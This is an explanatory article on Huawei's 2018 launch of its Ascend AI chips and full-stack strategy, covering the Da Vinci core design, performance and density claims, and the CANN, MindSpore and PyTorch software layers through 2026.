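# Huawei Connect 2018 and the Ascend AI chip strategy

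## What Huawei announced in Shanghai in October 2018

Huawei Connect is the annual conference of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. At the 2018 conference, held in Shanghai from 10 to 12 October, the company announced a strategy for artificial intelligence and a family of AI chips named Ascend. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented both on the first day. He promised a "full-stack, all-scenario" portfolio, meaning that Huawei would supply every layer from the chip to the tools for building applications, and that a single processor design, Da Vinci, would serve everything from earphones to data centers.

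Huawei had just overtaken Apple in smartphone shipments and was by some counts the world's largest supplier of network equipment to wireless carriers, according to Bloomberg's *China's Huawei Takes Aim at Qualcomm, Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2018). Its business selling computing to companies was much smaller. The enterprise division brought in 9% of revenue in 2017, according to Mo's *Huawei Takes Aim at Google, Nvidia With New Microchips* (2018). The cloud unit was a year old, and Alibaba dominated the Chinese market.

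Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, already designed processors for phones, telecom equipment and surveillance cameras, as CDRinfo noted. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactured them, according to Fortune (2019). Jiang (2018) wrote in *Huawei unveils new AI chips for servers* that Huawei had mainly used chips from Intel and Nvidia in its servers.

### Some basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running the network on example data many times and correcting it. Inference runs the trained network on new input, for instance to recognize a face. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and an AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for that arithmetic. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). Nvidia's accelerators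 grew out of graphics processors (GPUs).

An accelerator can calculate faster when it represents numbers in shorter, less precise formats. The lower precision is often acceptable for inference but usually not for training. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format, used for numbers with a fractional part, and INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and one PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. TOPS counts trillions of operations per second, usually on integers.

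A process node, such as 12 nm or 7 nm, is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes have smaller numbers, fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same work. In the autumn of 2018, 7 nm was the newest node, and Fortune (2018) described HiSilicon's Kirin 980 phone processor as the first confirmed 7 nm mobile chipset. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may hold several. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory.

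### Xu's case for the strategy

Xu began with the gap between AI research and its use. In the keynote, which Huawei (2018) streamed online, he counted 20,000 machine-learning papers, more than 1,100 new AI start-ups and US$14 billion of venture capital in 2017. Yet only 4% of enterprises had invested in AI or deployed it. He argued that one of the greatest bottlenecks was computing power, which was costly and scarce. Shortly before the conference, Zheng Yelai, the president of Huawei's cloud business, had also complained in Huawei Cloud's *Huawei's Zheng Yelai on Powering AI* (2018) that GPUs were in limited supply and took a long time to arrive.

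Both men had computing power to sell, and low adoption does not by itself point to a shortage of chips. Xu also put the supply of people with AI skills at 1% of what the world needed, which would hold companies back however cheap the hardware became. His list of ten changes that the industry needed went well beyond hardware:

1. Training that takes minutes or seconds instead of days or months.
2. Abundant and affordable computing power.
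3. AI that runs outside the cloud as well as in it, and respects users' privacy.
4. New algorithms that need less data and energy, and that are secure and explainable. Most of those in use, Xu said, dated from the 1980s.
5. Automation of the manual work in AI projects, above all the labeling of data.
6. Models that perform in practice as well as they do on a test set.
7. Models that update in real time as conditions change, without waiting for people to retrain them at intervals.
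8. Closer combination of AI with other technologies, such as databases and connected devices.
9. A single platform with which ordinary developers can build AI applications.
10. Many more trained people, chiefly "data science engineers" who take over routine tasks from scarce data scientists.

Huawei (2018) announced a five-part strategy the same day. The company would invest in basic research, build the full-stack portfolio, develop talent and an open ecosystem with universities and partners, add AI to its existing products, and use AI in its own routine work. Xu spent the rest of his speech on the portfolio and left the other four parts to colleagues.

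Huawei used "full stack" in its slogan to mean "chips, chip enablement, a training and inference framework, and application enablement". The Ascend chips were the bottom layer. The layers above them were CANN, a library and toolkit for programming the chips; MindSpore, a framework for building and running models; and ModelArts, a cloud service that takes a developer from raw data to a working model. "All scenarios" meant the places where AI might run: public and private clouds, edge computing "in all forms", connected industrial devices and consumer products. Edge computing processes data near its origin, for example in a box beside a camera, instead of in a distant data center.

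### The chips, the cluster and the Atlas products

Xu unveiled the Ascend 910, a data center chip mainly for training, and the Ascend 310, a chip for low-power work at the edge. The specifications below match those in *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides by Huawei engineers. The last row shows availability as of October 2018.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 310 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 256 TFLOPS | 8 TFLOPS |
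| INT8 speed | 512 TOPS | 16 TOPS |
| Process node | 7 nm | 12 nm |
| Power | 350 W | 8 W |
| Availability | Second quarter of 2019 | Already on sale |

Press accounts disagree on some of this. Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018* lists both chips as 7 nm, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu credits the 310 with 16 TFLOPS, confusing its integer speed with its floating-point speed. Mo expected deliveries of both chips to start by the second quarter of 2019, whereas Jiang and Li (2018), in *Huawei unveils two advanced AI chips as part of its 'big bet'*, reported that the 310 was available immediately. Xu supported the second account in a 2025 speech that Huawei published, dating the launch of the 310 to 2018 and the 910 to 2019. The 910 launched commercially in August 2019, according to VentureBeat (2019).

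Xu said that the 910 was twice as powerful as its nearest competitor, Nvidia's V100. This holds for peak speed, since ServeTheHome's *Huawei Ascend 910 Provides a NVIDIA AI Training Alternative* puts the V100 at 112 to 125 TFLOPS for deep learning. But a chip reaches its peak only while memory keeps it supplied with data, and the 910 had only about a third more memory bandwidth than the V100. Liao and colleagues give the 910's HBM a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, while Cutress (2018), in *Cambricon, Makers of Huawei's Kirin NPU IP, Build A Big AI Chip*, lists 0.9 for the V100. The 910 also drew more power (350 W against 250 to 300 W) despite its newer process node. Nobody could buy a 910 yet, which is why the market research firm Tractica, in *Huawei Goes All-In with Full Stack AI, Competing Head-to-Head with Google*, judged that Nvidia still led among chips on the market.

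Huawei also planned to link 1,024 of the 910s into one training system, the Ascend Cluster, and to offer it on its public cloud from the second quarter of 2019. The cluster would reach 256 petaflops and hold 32 terabytes of HBM, or 32 gigabytes per chip. (The trade publication DCD reported 256 teraflops, which is the speed of a single 910.) Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, and the time this takes tends to grow with the number of chips. Dang Wenshuan, Huawei's chief strategy architect, who spoke after Xu, said the chips had kept more than 90% of the ideal speed in the company's laboratory tests, but he did not say how many chips were used.

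Huawei based five products on the 310. Four were in the Atlas line: the Atlas 200, a module for other manufacturers' devices; the Atlas 300, an accelerator card; the Atlas 500, a small edge station; and the Atlas 800, a ready-made appliance for private clouds. The fifth, the MDC 600, was a computer for self-driving vehicles. Huawei promised that smaller Ascend designs for phones, wearables and other devices would follow in 2019.

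### Why Huawei would not sell the chips alone

A customer could buy a module, card or server with an Ascend chip inside, or rent computing time in Huawei's cloud, but could not buy the bare chip. According to DCD, when reporters asked Xu about a rumor that Huawei would supply Microsoft, he dismissed it as "fabrication by the media" because "the chips are not for sale". He concluded that Huawei competed only with sellers of hardware and cloud services, not with chipmakers such as Qualcomm and AMD.

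Xu's claim that Huawei would not compete with the big American vendors is true of the sales contract but otherwise doubtful. A company that fills its data center with Ascend servers does not need Nvidia accelerators for the same work, and Jiang wrote that Huawei's efforts would pit it against those vendors anyway. Still, Huawei did not plan to drop them. Qiu Heng, the marketing president of its enterprise business, said that its servers would use a mix of its own and other companies' chips to cover different price points.

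Huawei had a commercial reason to sell packages. In *Huawei unveils range of AI chips* (Ma, 2018), Wang Yanhui of the Mobile China Alliance said that Nvidia had many clients and a well-established ecosystem, and that better specifications alone would not win those clients over. He thought that chips and services together might appeal to them more. Tractica picked up a hint, without details, that Huawei could one day sell chips separately for edge devices.

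Reporters also asked why Huawei had developed its own NPU design when it already had a supplier. Cambricon, a Beijing start-up founded in 2016, licensed its designs to Huawei, and HiSilicon built them into the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. Xu told Ma that these designs were "quite good" but could not support all of Huawei's scenarios. He wanted one architecture that could deliver both very large computing capacity and very low power consumption.

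By then Cambricon was also moving into data centers. Cutress had reported in May 2018 that its MLU100 chip offered 64 TFLOPS at FP16 in its standard mode, a quarter of the speed Huawei later announced for the 910. Xu's technical reason is therefore plausible, though Huawei would have made the same decision if it wanted to control its own technology. Lu (2020), in *Cambricon*, saw Huawei's decision as part of an industry-wide trend toward self-sufficiency and named Apple as another example.

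The change reached Huawei's phones only in 2019. The Kirin 970 contained the Cambricon-1A design and the Kirin 980 its successor, the 1H, according to CnTechPost's *IPO prospectus unveils Cambricon's mystery* (2020). The first phone with a Kirin 980, a flagship, was due six days after Xu's speech and still used the technology Huawei had declared insufficient. CnTechPost dates the switch to the Kirin 990, but Synced's *Huawei 7nm Kirin 810 Beats Snapdragon 855 and Kirin 980* (2019) reported in June 2019 that the earlier, mid-range Kirin 810 had a Da Vinci NPU. Huawei's payments to Cambricon fell from about 110 million yuan in 2018 to 64 million in 2019. Its share of Cambricon's revenue fell much further, from 98% to 14%, because the start-up had found large customers for its data-center products.

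### The search for developers, and first reactions

Huawei needed programmers who would write for its chips, and it set a target of one million within three years. Reports differ on who would count toward it. Basu, in *Huawei launches vision to build AI tech and talent*, wrote of "AI developers and partners", while Tractica described developers using Huawei's AI platform. The journalist Xu Wei (2018), in *China's Huawei Aims to Cultivate 1 Million AI Talents in Three Years*, described people Huawei would help educate. The target is far easier to hit under this last definition, since a student can finish a course and never use an Ascend chip again.

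The company set aside CNY 1 billion for talent, mostly for Chinese universities and research institutes. On 12 October Huawei (2018) put the sum at more than US$140 million and said it included cloud resources and software, so part of the investment was in kind. Spread across a million people, that is about CNY 1,000 each. Developers would get 20 hours of free introductory training, a three-week camp for beginners and contests, while partners would get 1,000 free development kits.

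Tractica, which attended at Huawei's invitation, found the plan bigger than anyone had expected. In its view, only Google offered a comparable stack, with its own accelerator (the TPU), framework (TensorFlow) and cloud. The two stacks had similar parts, but Google's was more mature. Developers had been using TensorFlow since 2015, while Dang promised the complete MindSpore for early 2019. Tractica called Huawei's goal of a million developers ambitious. It thought Huawei would have to convince programmers and businesses that it could compete outside telecommunications with Google and with China's internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

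Huawei's marketing chief conceded during the conference that there was "a bubble in the industry", but said Huawei was investing because it still believed AI was the future. Honovich (2018), in *Huawei Admits AI "Bubble"*, found the admission strange but honest.

Forrester thought Huawei was on the right track and named regulatory barriers in the United States among its main challenges. The United States had long kept out Huawei's network equipment, and Australia had barred the company from its 5G networks that August. Mo recalled that Huawei's rival ZTE had nearly shut down earlier in 2018 after losing its American suppliers over sanctions violations. Ascend faced the same danger because HiSilicon relied on TSMC to make its chips and on two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, for design software.

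## "All-scenario": one processor design from earphones to data centers

In the keynote that Huawei streamed in 2018, Dang Wenshuan gave figures for the range that "all scenarios" covered. An earphone needed about 20 million operations per second and a cloud service up to 200 trillion, which is 10 million times as many. Power budgets ran from milliwatts to more than 200 watts, and model sizes ranged from 10 kilobytes to 300 megabytes or more. Dang also expected some devices to train models themselves, so that private data could stay on the device.

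His case for using one architecture across this range rested on software. Developers would write each operator (one computational step of a neural network, such as a matrix multiplication) only once, and could reuse their code and experience on different kinds of device. Huawei would save effort too. In *Ascend*, the Huawei engineers Hu, Xia and colleagues (2021) accepted that every application has, in theory, its own ideal architecture, but argued that the cost of designing chips and programming tools forces a compromise. At Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design, a listener asked whether one architecture could really cover both edge and data center. The answer, as recorded by Cutress (2019) in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, was that the software stack took so much work that the chips needed to conform.

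Dang saw two ways to build such an architecture. Huawei could design a core for the smallest device and put many copies of it into the larger ones, but that would waste an unacceptable amount of power and chip area. Or it could design a core for the largest device and cut it down for the others, but that would make scheduling work in software very complicated. His description of Da Vinci fits the second approach, since it starts with a full-size matrix unit and shrinks it for phones.

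### Inside a Da Vinci core

The 2019 Hot Chips slides by Liao and colleagues show a core with three calculating units. The scalar unit handles single numbers. It works out memory addresses, runs loops and sends instructions to the rest of the core. Huawei's *Compute Units* likens it to a "mini CPU". The vector unit applies one operation to a row of numbers, up to 128 at a time in FP16. Its tasks include computing activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's layers. The cube unit multiplies small matrices and does most of the arithmetic.

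A full-size cube multiplies two 16×16 matrices in one clock cycle. Each matrix holds 256 numbers, so the cube takes in 512. The result also has 256 entries, each a sum of 16 products, so the cube performs 256 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds and uses every input number in 16 of them. A vector unit given the same 512 numbers as 256 pairs could do only 256 multiplications.

Larger cubes do more calculations per input. A cube of side N does N³ multiply-adds on 2N² inputs, or N/2 per input. That is eight for a side of 16 and two for a side of 4. This is one reason a data center chip made of very small cores would be wasteful.

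The core keeps its data in several small buffers. A typical matrix multiplication uses them as follows:

1. The memory transfer engine copies a block of each matrix from outside the core into the L1 buffer, which holds 1 MB.
2. It copies smaller tiles from L1 into two 64 KB buffers, L0A and L0B, which feed the cube. It can rearrange the data on the way, for instance by transposing a matrix.
3. The cube multiplies the tiles and adds the products to running totals in a third buffer, L0C (256 KB).
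4. The vector unit reads the totals, applies the activation function and puts the results in the Unified Buffer (also 256 KB).
5. The transfer engine copies the results out of the core.

A CPU fills its caches automatically, but on Da Vinci the software has to order each of these copies. This gives programmers close control over which data stay near the cube for reuse, but a programmer or compiler writer has to plan around the exact size of every buffer.

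The transfer engine, the vector unit and the cube each have their own instruction queue and run independently. The cube can therefore multiply one tile while the transfer engine fetches the next and the vector unit finishes the previous one. Where the order matters, the software must add signals to enforce it. Otherwise, the vector unit might read a buffer before the data has arrived, or the transfer engine might overwrite numbers still in use.

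The designers also had to decide how large to make the vector unit. In a full-size core, the cube does 8,192 operations per cycle and the vector unit 256, a ratio of 32 to 1. Different layers of a network need different ratios, so no fixed ratio suits them all. Huawei aimed to have the vector unit finish its share of the work while the cube was still busy.

### From one core to a whole chip

The peak speed of the 910 follows from the size of the cube. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so a core does 8,192 per cycle. TechInsights, a firm that analyzes chips, gives the 910 as 32 cores at 1.0 GHz:

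32 × 8,192 × 1 billion cycles per second ≈ 262 trillion operations per second

This is about 2% more than the advertised 256 TFLOPS, which Huawei gets by rounding each core to 8 TFLOPS. The same calculation gives 8.2 TFLOPS for the 310's two cores at 500 MHz, compared with an advertised 8.

The cubes reach this speed only if new tiles arrive every cycle, and the chip's main memory is far too slow for that. Liao and colleagues set out the gap in round numbers:

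| Source of data | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Share of what the arithmetic units could use |
|---|---|---|
| L0 buffers | 2,048 | All |
| L1 buffers | 200 | 1/10 |
| L2 memory, shared by the cores | 20 | 1/100 |
| HBM | 1 | 1/2,000 |
| Other chips in the same node | 0.05 | 1/40,000 |
| Other nodes | 0.01 | 1/200,000 |

The L2 figure looks high, because another slide in the same deck gives 4 TB/s. Either way, the chip has to use each number many times before fetching another. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix multiplication on the 910, divides 256 TFLOPS by the actual HBM bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s and finds that a program must do about 213 operations for every byte it fetches. The figure is 153 for Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and 295 for the later H100, so the 910's requirement was high but not unusual.

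Large matrix multiplications can meet this requirement. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ operations and, in FP16, moves at least 6n² bytes (two matrices in and one out). That is n/3 operations per byte, so the matrices need about 640 rows and columns. Adding two long lists of numbers falls far short of it because each addition moves six bytes. HBM bandwidth then limits the chip to 0.2 TFLOPS, less than a thousandth of its peak.

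### Five series, three core sizes

| Series | Power | Intended device | Cube operations per core per cycle | First product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Milliwatts | Earphones | – | None known |
| Tiny | Part of a phone chip's budget | Wearables, phones | 512 | Kirin 990 |
| Lite | Part of a phone chip's budget | Phones | 4,096 | Kirin 810 |
| Mini | 8 W | Edge equipment | 8,192 | Ascend 310 |
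| Max | 310 W | Data centers | 8,192 | Ascend 910 |

The Ascend 310 (Mini) and Ascend 910 (Max) use the same full-size core. The 310, designed for the edge, has two cores, while the 910, designed for data centers, has 32 running at twice the clock speed. Huawei reduced the core itself only for phones and smaller devices.

Xu launched the 910 in August 2019 at an event that the Chinese broadcaster CGTN carried in *Live* (2019). He said that, of the smaller series, Lite was already in Honor and Nova phones and Tiny would reach the market in the coming Kirin 990. (The transcript gives the first phone chip as the Kirin 980, but the 980 had a Cambricon design, so he almost certainly meant the 810.) A 2020 version of the slides by Liao and colleagues confirms that the 990 contained a Lite core. Xu also gave the 910's maximum power as 310 W, 40 W below the original specification.

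Nano seems never to have become a product. Xu had promised it for 2019, and at the August launch he still listed it in the series and said Huawei had delivered its whole portfolio, but he named no chip that used it. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 slides include a core smaller than Tiny.

Without Nano, the family covered much less than Dang's range. At the 310's clock speed, a Tiny core would do about 256 billion operations per second, a thousandth of the 910's speed but nearly 13,000 times what Dang's earphone needed. Huawei still put one design into phones, edge devices and data centers. Hu and colleagues count more than 100 million chips in products by 2021, most of them presumably in phones.

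### Does a shared core make software portable?

Dang promised that one instruction set would serve every size of core. But code for a full-size core divides its matrices into blocks that fit that core's buffers, and Dang said that memory capacity would vary between versions. Bandwidth also varies. According to the slides, each core in the 910 can draw about 94 GB/s from L2, a Lite core gets 38.4 GB/s, and a Tiny core has no connection to L2.

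Some of this adjustment happens outside the core. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao et al., 2026), a Huawei paper on generating operators with AI, describes an Ascend operator as two programs. One runs on the host computer and decides how to divide the data. The other runs on the cores and does the calculation. In a simple case, a new core size might require changes only to the host program. Huawei's *Abstract Hardware Architecture* also gives programmers a simplified model of the core that "shields the differences between different hardware".

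Such a model can help an operator give correct results on several chips, but it cannot make the operator fast on all of them. Pan and colleagues had AI agents rewrite a generated operator that already worked on the 910 series. Over 20 rounds, with each version tested on the chip, the running time fell by 46.6%. Dang's promise that developers would write an operator once is therefore believable if it means getting correct results on similar cores, but anyone who wants the advertised speed has to tune the code for each chip.

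### The "greatest computing density" claim

Xu said in 2018 that the 910 had the greatest computing density of any single chip in the world. Liao and colleagues supported this with a slide comparing the 910, at 256 TFLOPS in 182.4 mm², with Nvidia's V100, at 120 TFLOPS in 416 mm². Elsewhere in the deck, they list the 910's compute die as 456 mm². The 182.4 mm² covers only its 32 cores, each 1.9 × 3 mm. The V100's area also appears to cover only its cores, since it equals 80 times the 5.2 mm² listed for one GPU core.

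Huawei thus treated both chips alike, but buyers get whole chips, and the V100 was made on an older 12 nm process. The table shows density calculated in other ways, in FP16 TFLOPS per square millimeter. The V100's full area of 815 mm² comes from a comparison by Alibaba (2020).

| Area counted | Ascend 910 | V100 | 910's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores only | 1.40 | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| Compute die | 0.56 | 0.15 | 3.8 times |
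| Compute die and the 910's separate input/output die | 0.41 | 0.15 | 2.8 times |
| One core, with its area scaled to 12 nm | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.9 times |

The third row is the fairest comparison of complete processors, because the V100 has its input and output circuits on its only die. In the last row, which uses Huawei's own adjustment for the process node, more than half of the advertised advantage appears to come from newer manufacturing. Still, the 910 leads in every row. It even stays slightly ahead of the A100, which reaches 312 TFLOPS in 826 mm², or 0.38 per mm². Xu's claim was fair for peak arithmetic among chips with published sizes, which did not include Google's TPU.

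### Measured speed

The 910's lead shrank when it ran real networks. At the 2019 launch, Xu reported that it trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, at 1,803 images per second, against 965 for an unnamed mainstream chip. The 2020 slides show the 910 with Huawei's MindSpore software and the other chip with TensorFlow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hardware.

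Later results that TechInsights collected from Huawei put the 910 only 9% ahead of the V100 on ResNet-50 and about 25% ahead on BERT, a language model. In clusters of 512 chips, the 910 was 32% faster than the V100 at training ResNet-50 and reached about 90% of the A100's score. Hu and colleagues similarly reported "comparable or even better performance in different applications" in their own tests. The 910 should have done better with twice the V100's peak speed, but it had only a third more memory bandwidth.

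An outside team led by Du Xiaoyong at Renmin University found a similar pattern when it tested the 310 and the 910, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amid US restrictions, research points to new opportunities for China's most powerful AI chip*. The chips used less power than GPUs and beat the V100 on certain models, but the team judged them unsuitable for sparse workloads, where most values are zero and the useful ones are scattered in memory. The core's design explains this well. *Ascend to Science* (2026), which explores Ascend chips for scientific computing, notes that the cube is fast only on regular tiles with plenty of arithmetic, while the more flexible vector unit is slower and depends more on memory.

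### How the core has changed

Huawei's later changes mostly concern the vector side. The 910B, which appeared in 2022, has two vector units for each cube. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the single unit had probably been limiting the cube's performance. The 910B has fewer active cores than the 910 (20 to 25 instead of 30 to 32), but its fastest version peaks at 400 TFLOPS, compared with 320 for the fastest 910. CSET attributes half of that increase to a higher clock speed and a quarter to the extra vector units. The remaining quarter arose because Huawei had begun to include vector operations in the total.

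In the 910B and 910C, Huawei also split the core in two, putting the cube and vector units on separate cores with their own scalar units and instruction streams, as its *NPU Architecture Version 220x* explains. The two units can work more independently but are no longer directly connected. In the original design, the cube passed its results to the vector unit through L0C, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026), a study of sparse matrix multiplication. Now the results have to go through global memory (the L2 cache and HBM). The local buffers are also smaller than in 2019, with a 512 KB L1 and a 128 KB L0C, according to *AMLA* (2025), a paper on a faster attention operator for language models. The shared L2 cache grew from 32 to 192 MB, which should keep some of the extra traffic out of HBM.

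The split can slow language models that store their parameters in a compressed format. The vector units often have to expand the parameters before the cube can multiply them, and *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) identifies this step as a bottleneck on the 910B. It proposes breaking up the other input, the activations, so that the cube can multiply 8-bit integers directly.

Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 300x*, however, shows that the Atlas 200I and 500 A2 edge products still have both units on one core. Edge and data center chips shared the same full-size core in 2019, but now even the core's basic layout differs between them.

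Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, promised that the Ascend 950 series would have more vector computing power and combine two styles of processing. In the older style, SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), one instruction acts on a row of numbers. In SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the style Nvidia's GPUs use, many threads run the same program but can each fetch data from a different place. Each of the 950's vector cores can run up to 2,048 threads, according to Pan and colleagues. Xu also said that the smallest unit of memory access would shrink from 512 to 128 bytes. A program that needs one four-byte number from a random address would then use about 3% of the data it fetches, instead of less than 1%. Both changes address the weakness that Du's team found.

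Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* documents a core with this SIMT hardware. Its cube still multiplies two 16×16 FP16 matrices per cycle, as Dang described in 2018, though it also accepts newer 8-bit formats. The cube and vector cores remain separate, but Huawei has restored a direct path from L0C to the Unified Buffer. The vector units can now keep intermediate results in registers, small stores inside the unit, instead of writing them back to a buffer after every step.

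Old code does not automatically benefit from these changes. Huawei removed some of the earlier copying routes and changed the data layout of L0A, so operators that rely on those details need new code. Pan and colleagues have several competing methods of generating operators for the 910 series. On the 950, only one of these can produce vector operators or operators that combine the cube and vector units, and another handles only SIMT operators. When they convert vector code to use the new registers, they change one region at a time and check that the results still match bit for bit. In a tutorial, Huawei (2026) conceded that low-level programming for the new platform "is a bit complicated".

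Pan and colleagues also measured 53 operators on the 950PR, one of the two chips in the series. The best versions from their AI agents ran on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline and passed 98% of the hidden tests. On a 100-point scale where speed counts for half the score, the easiest operators averaged 92 in those tests and the hardest averaged 63.

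## "Full stack": the software between the chip and the application

Most AI developers never program a Da Vinci core directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or MindSpore, and the software below translates it for the chip. The 2019 slides by Liao and colleagues show the route. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds a constant to each result and applies an activation function:

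1. The developer writes the three steps in the framework, usually in a few lines of Python.
2. The graph engine treats the model as a graph of connected steps and rearranges it. It might merge these three into one, so that the intermediate results never leave the core.
3. CANN supplies an operator for each remaining step, written for the particular chip. If the library lacks one, the developer has to add it.
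4. The task scheduler assigns the work to the cores of one machine or a whole cluster.

ModelArts, the layer above these, combined services for preparing data, training a model, managing versions and deploying the result, which companies otherwise had to assemble themselves. In Huawei's streamed 2018 keynote, Dang Wenshuan said it should turn a specialist's job into a basic skill for ordinary engineers. Dang particularly emphasized monitoring a model after deployment so that the customer could adapt it in time.

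### Why operators are the hard part

Dang expected the variety of operators to grow quickly, because researchers kept inventing new kinds of network and applications differed in the precision and resources they needed. Each new operator needs a program for the chip, and the programmer has to decide how to cut the data into tiles, what order to process them in and which buffers should hold them. Liao and colleagues put the number of valid arrangements in the millions. All of them give the right answer, but some run much faster than others.

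The slides set out three levels of programming tools:

| Tool | What the programmer controls | Intended library writers | Closest GPU tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE C | The core's individual units and their timing | Experts | – |
| TIK | Loops and parallel threads | Skilled programmers | CUDA, OpenCL |
| TBE | The mathematical formula | Novices | TVM, XLA |

With TIK, the programmer writes ordinary nested loops and can add software threads to any of them so that successive passes can overlap. With TBE, a compiler works out the arrangement from the formula.

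TBE is evidently the tool that Dang had presented in 2018 as Tensor Engine. He said it would automate the development, optimization and tuning of operators. His example was ReduceSum, which adds up the numbers in an array. Tensor Engine needed 22 lines of code instead of 63, and he called this almost three times greater development efficiency. (The transcript is unclear about which tool needed the 63 lines.)

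Shorter code is usually quicker to write and easier to check, but a line count does not measure how fast the operator runs or how long the programmer spent tuning it. ReduceSum is also an easy case because it uses each number only once, so there is little data reuse to plan.

Programming for Ascend chips is not yet fully automated. Huawei's *CANN Commercial Version* documentation still covers TBE and low-level CCE programming, alongside the newer Ascend C, which *ENEC* (2026) describes as a C++ programming model for fast operators. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, found that tuning relies heavily on experts' rules of thumb, which often don't work for other chips, operators or data sizes.

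### MindSpore and PyTorch

Dang conceded that the market for frameworks was already crowded, but said none met Huawei's requirements. MindSpore would handle both training and inference on devices, edge equipment and the cloud, and developers would work the same way on all three. The version for devices would take up less than 2 MB and need at most 50 MB of working memory, a fifth of what the nearest alternative used. Dang promised both this version and the complete framework for early 2019.

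Huawei launched MindSpore with the Ascend 910 that August, several months late. It published the source code at the end of March 2020 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify the code, including in commercial products.

MindSpore may be faster than PyTorch on Ascend. *AcOrch* (2026), a study of training graph neural networks, cites benchmarks in which MindSpore outperformed PyTorch there. Several recent projects used PyTorch anyway, and existing code is a likely reason. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, was trained and served entirely on Ascend. One imported module redirected PyTorch's calls for Nvidia hardware to the NPU, so those calls did not have to be rewritten throughout the model. The attention operators in the image decoder and the code that runs the model's expert subnetworks still had to be rebuilt. *PanguMotion* (2026),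 which predicts the movement of vehicles, also kept PyTorch but replaced attention operators that required a GPU.

Huawei now supports both frameworks. It maintains *TorchNPU*, a plug-in that connects PyTorch to Ascend, and released version 2.14.0 in October 2026. Ascend therefore no longer depends on developers adopting MindSpore, which now has a more specialized role. In December 2025, Huanqiu reported that MindSpore's developers were concentrating on SuperPoDs, Huawei's name for many Ascend chips linked so closely that they work as one machine. The aircraft maker COMAC has used MindSpore to build a wing-design tool.

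### One company's stack against CUDA

Huawei wanted to supply every layer but did not require customers to use them all. Dang called the stack open. Developers could convert trained models from all the major open-source frameworks to run on Ascend, and Huawei's cloud would continue to offer GPUs. Conversion helped with inference on finished models but did much less for teams that wanted to keep training in their usual framework.

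A company that controls the whole stack can fit each layer to the others. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team did this with a language model. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning each piece of text passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. The team simulated about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B before choosing one with 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. Wide layers suited the chip because it had plenty of computing power relative to its memory and communication bandwidth. In the simulation, the chosen design trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers of the same width, although having fewer layers would by itself account for about half of that gain. The simulator was fairly accurate, predicting 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2.

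The case against Huawei's approach is that developers had already chosen CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Like Huawei, Nvidia controls its chips and the software closest to them, but it did not need its own framework to win developers because PyTorch and TensorFlow already ran well on its hardware. Even in China, developers relied almost exclusively on CUDA for training and inference, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, Chu (2026) reported that engineers had spent years tuning most inference software for CUDA, while adapting it to Ascend took a lot of work and was slow to bring benefits.

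CUDA's lead is also self-reinforcing. *SLAI T-Rex* notes that AI models have learned to write CUDA code from many public examples, whereas Ascend's programming languages are uncommon. Models writing code for Ascend also have to keep each operator's host and chip programs consistent.

Huawei could benefit from integration in its own projects, but it could not expect outsiders to abandon years of working code. Its promise of compatibility was therefore essential to selling the chips.

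### Complaints, and the decision to open CANN

In his 2025 speech, Xu said that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released its R1 model openly that January. He did not list them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes later problems in detail, based on serving two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910-series chips.

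Yu used vLLM-Ascend, an adaptation of the vLLM inference software, and had to make twelve changes to its source code. Some defects appeared only when the first real request arrived. Another silently corrupted the output when Yu split the model into two consecutive stages on different chips. Yu also turned off several speed optimizations because they caused errors. For one of the two versions, total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when Yu added more. Under sustained load, faults in the operators sometimes stopped the service, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

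Both versions eventually gave correct results, and Yu concluded that the hardware was capable but that the main burden was engineering work. The study covers only one machine and one line of software, and its models were deliberately demanding, so simpler ones should cause less trouble. Still, Yu traced many of the problems to features that worked separately but that nobody had tested together. A large community of users tends to find such faults early, which is one of CUDA's main advantages.

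In response to customers, Huawei had announced on 5 August 2025 that it would earn its money from hardware and open much of the software by 31 December. Under Xu's terms, Huawei would publish the source code of most of CANN, but would open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set. A virtual instruction set gives programmers one set of commands that software translates for each generation of chip. An open interface lets other tools connect to a component without revealing how it works.

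| Component | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
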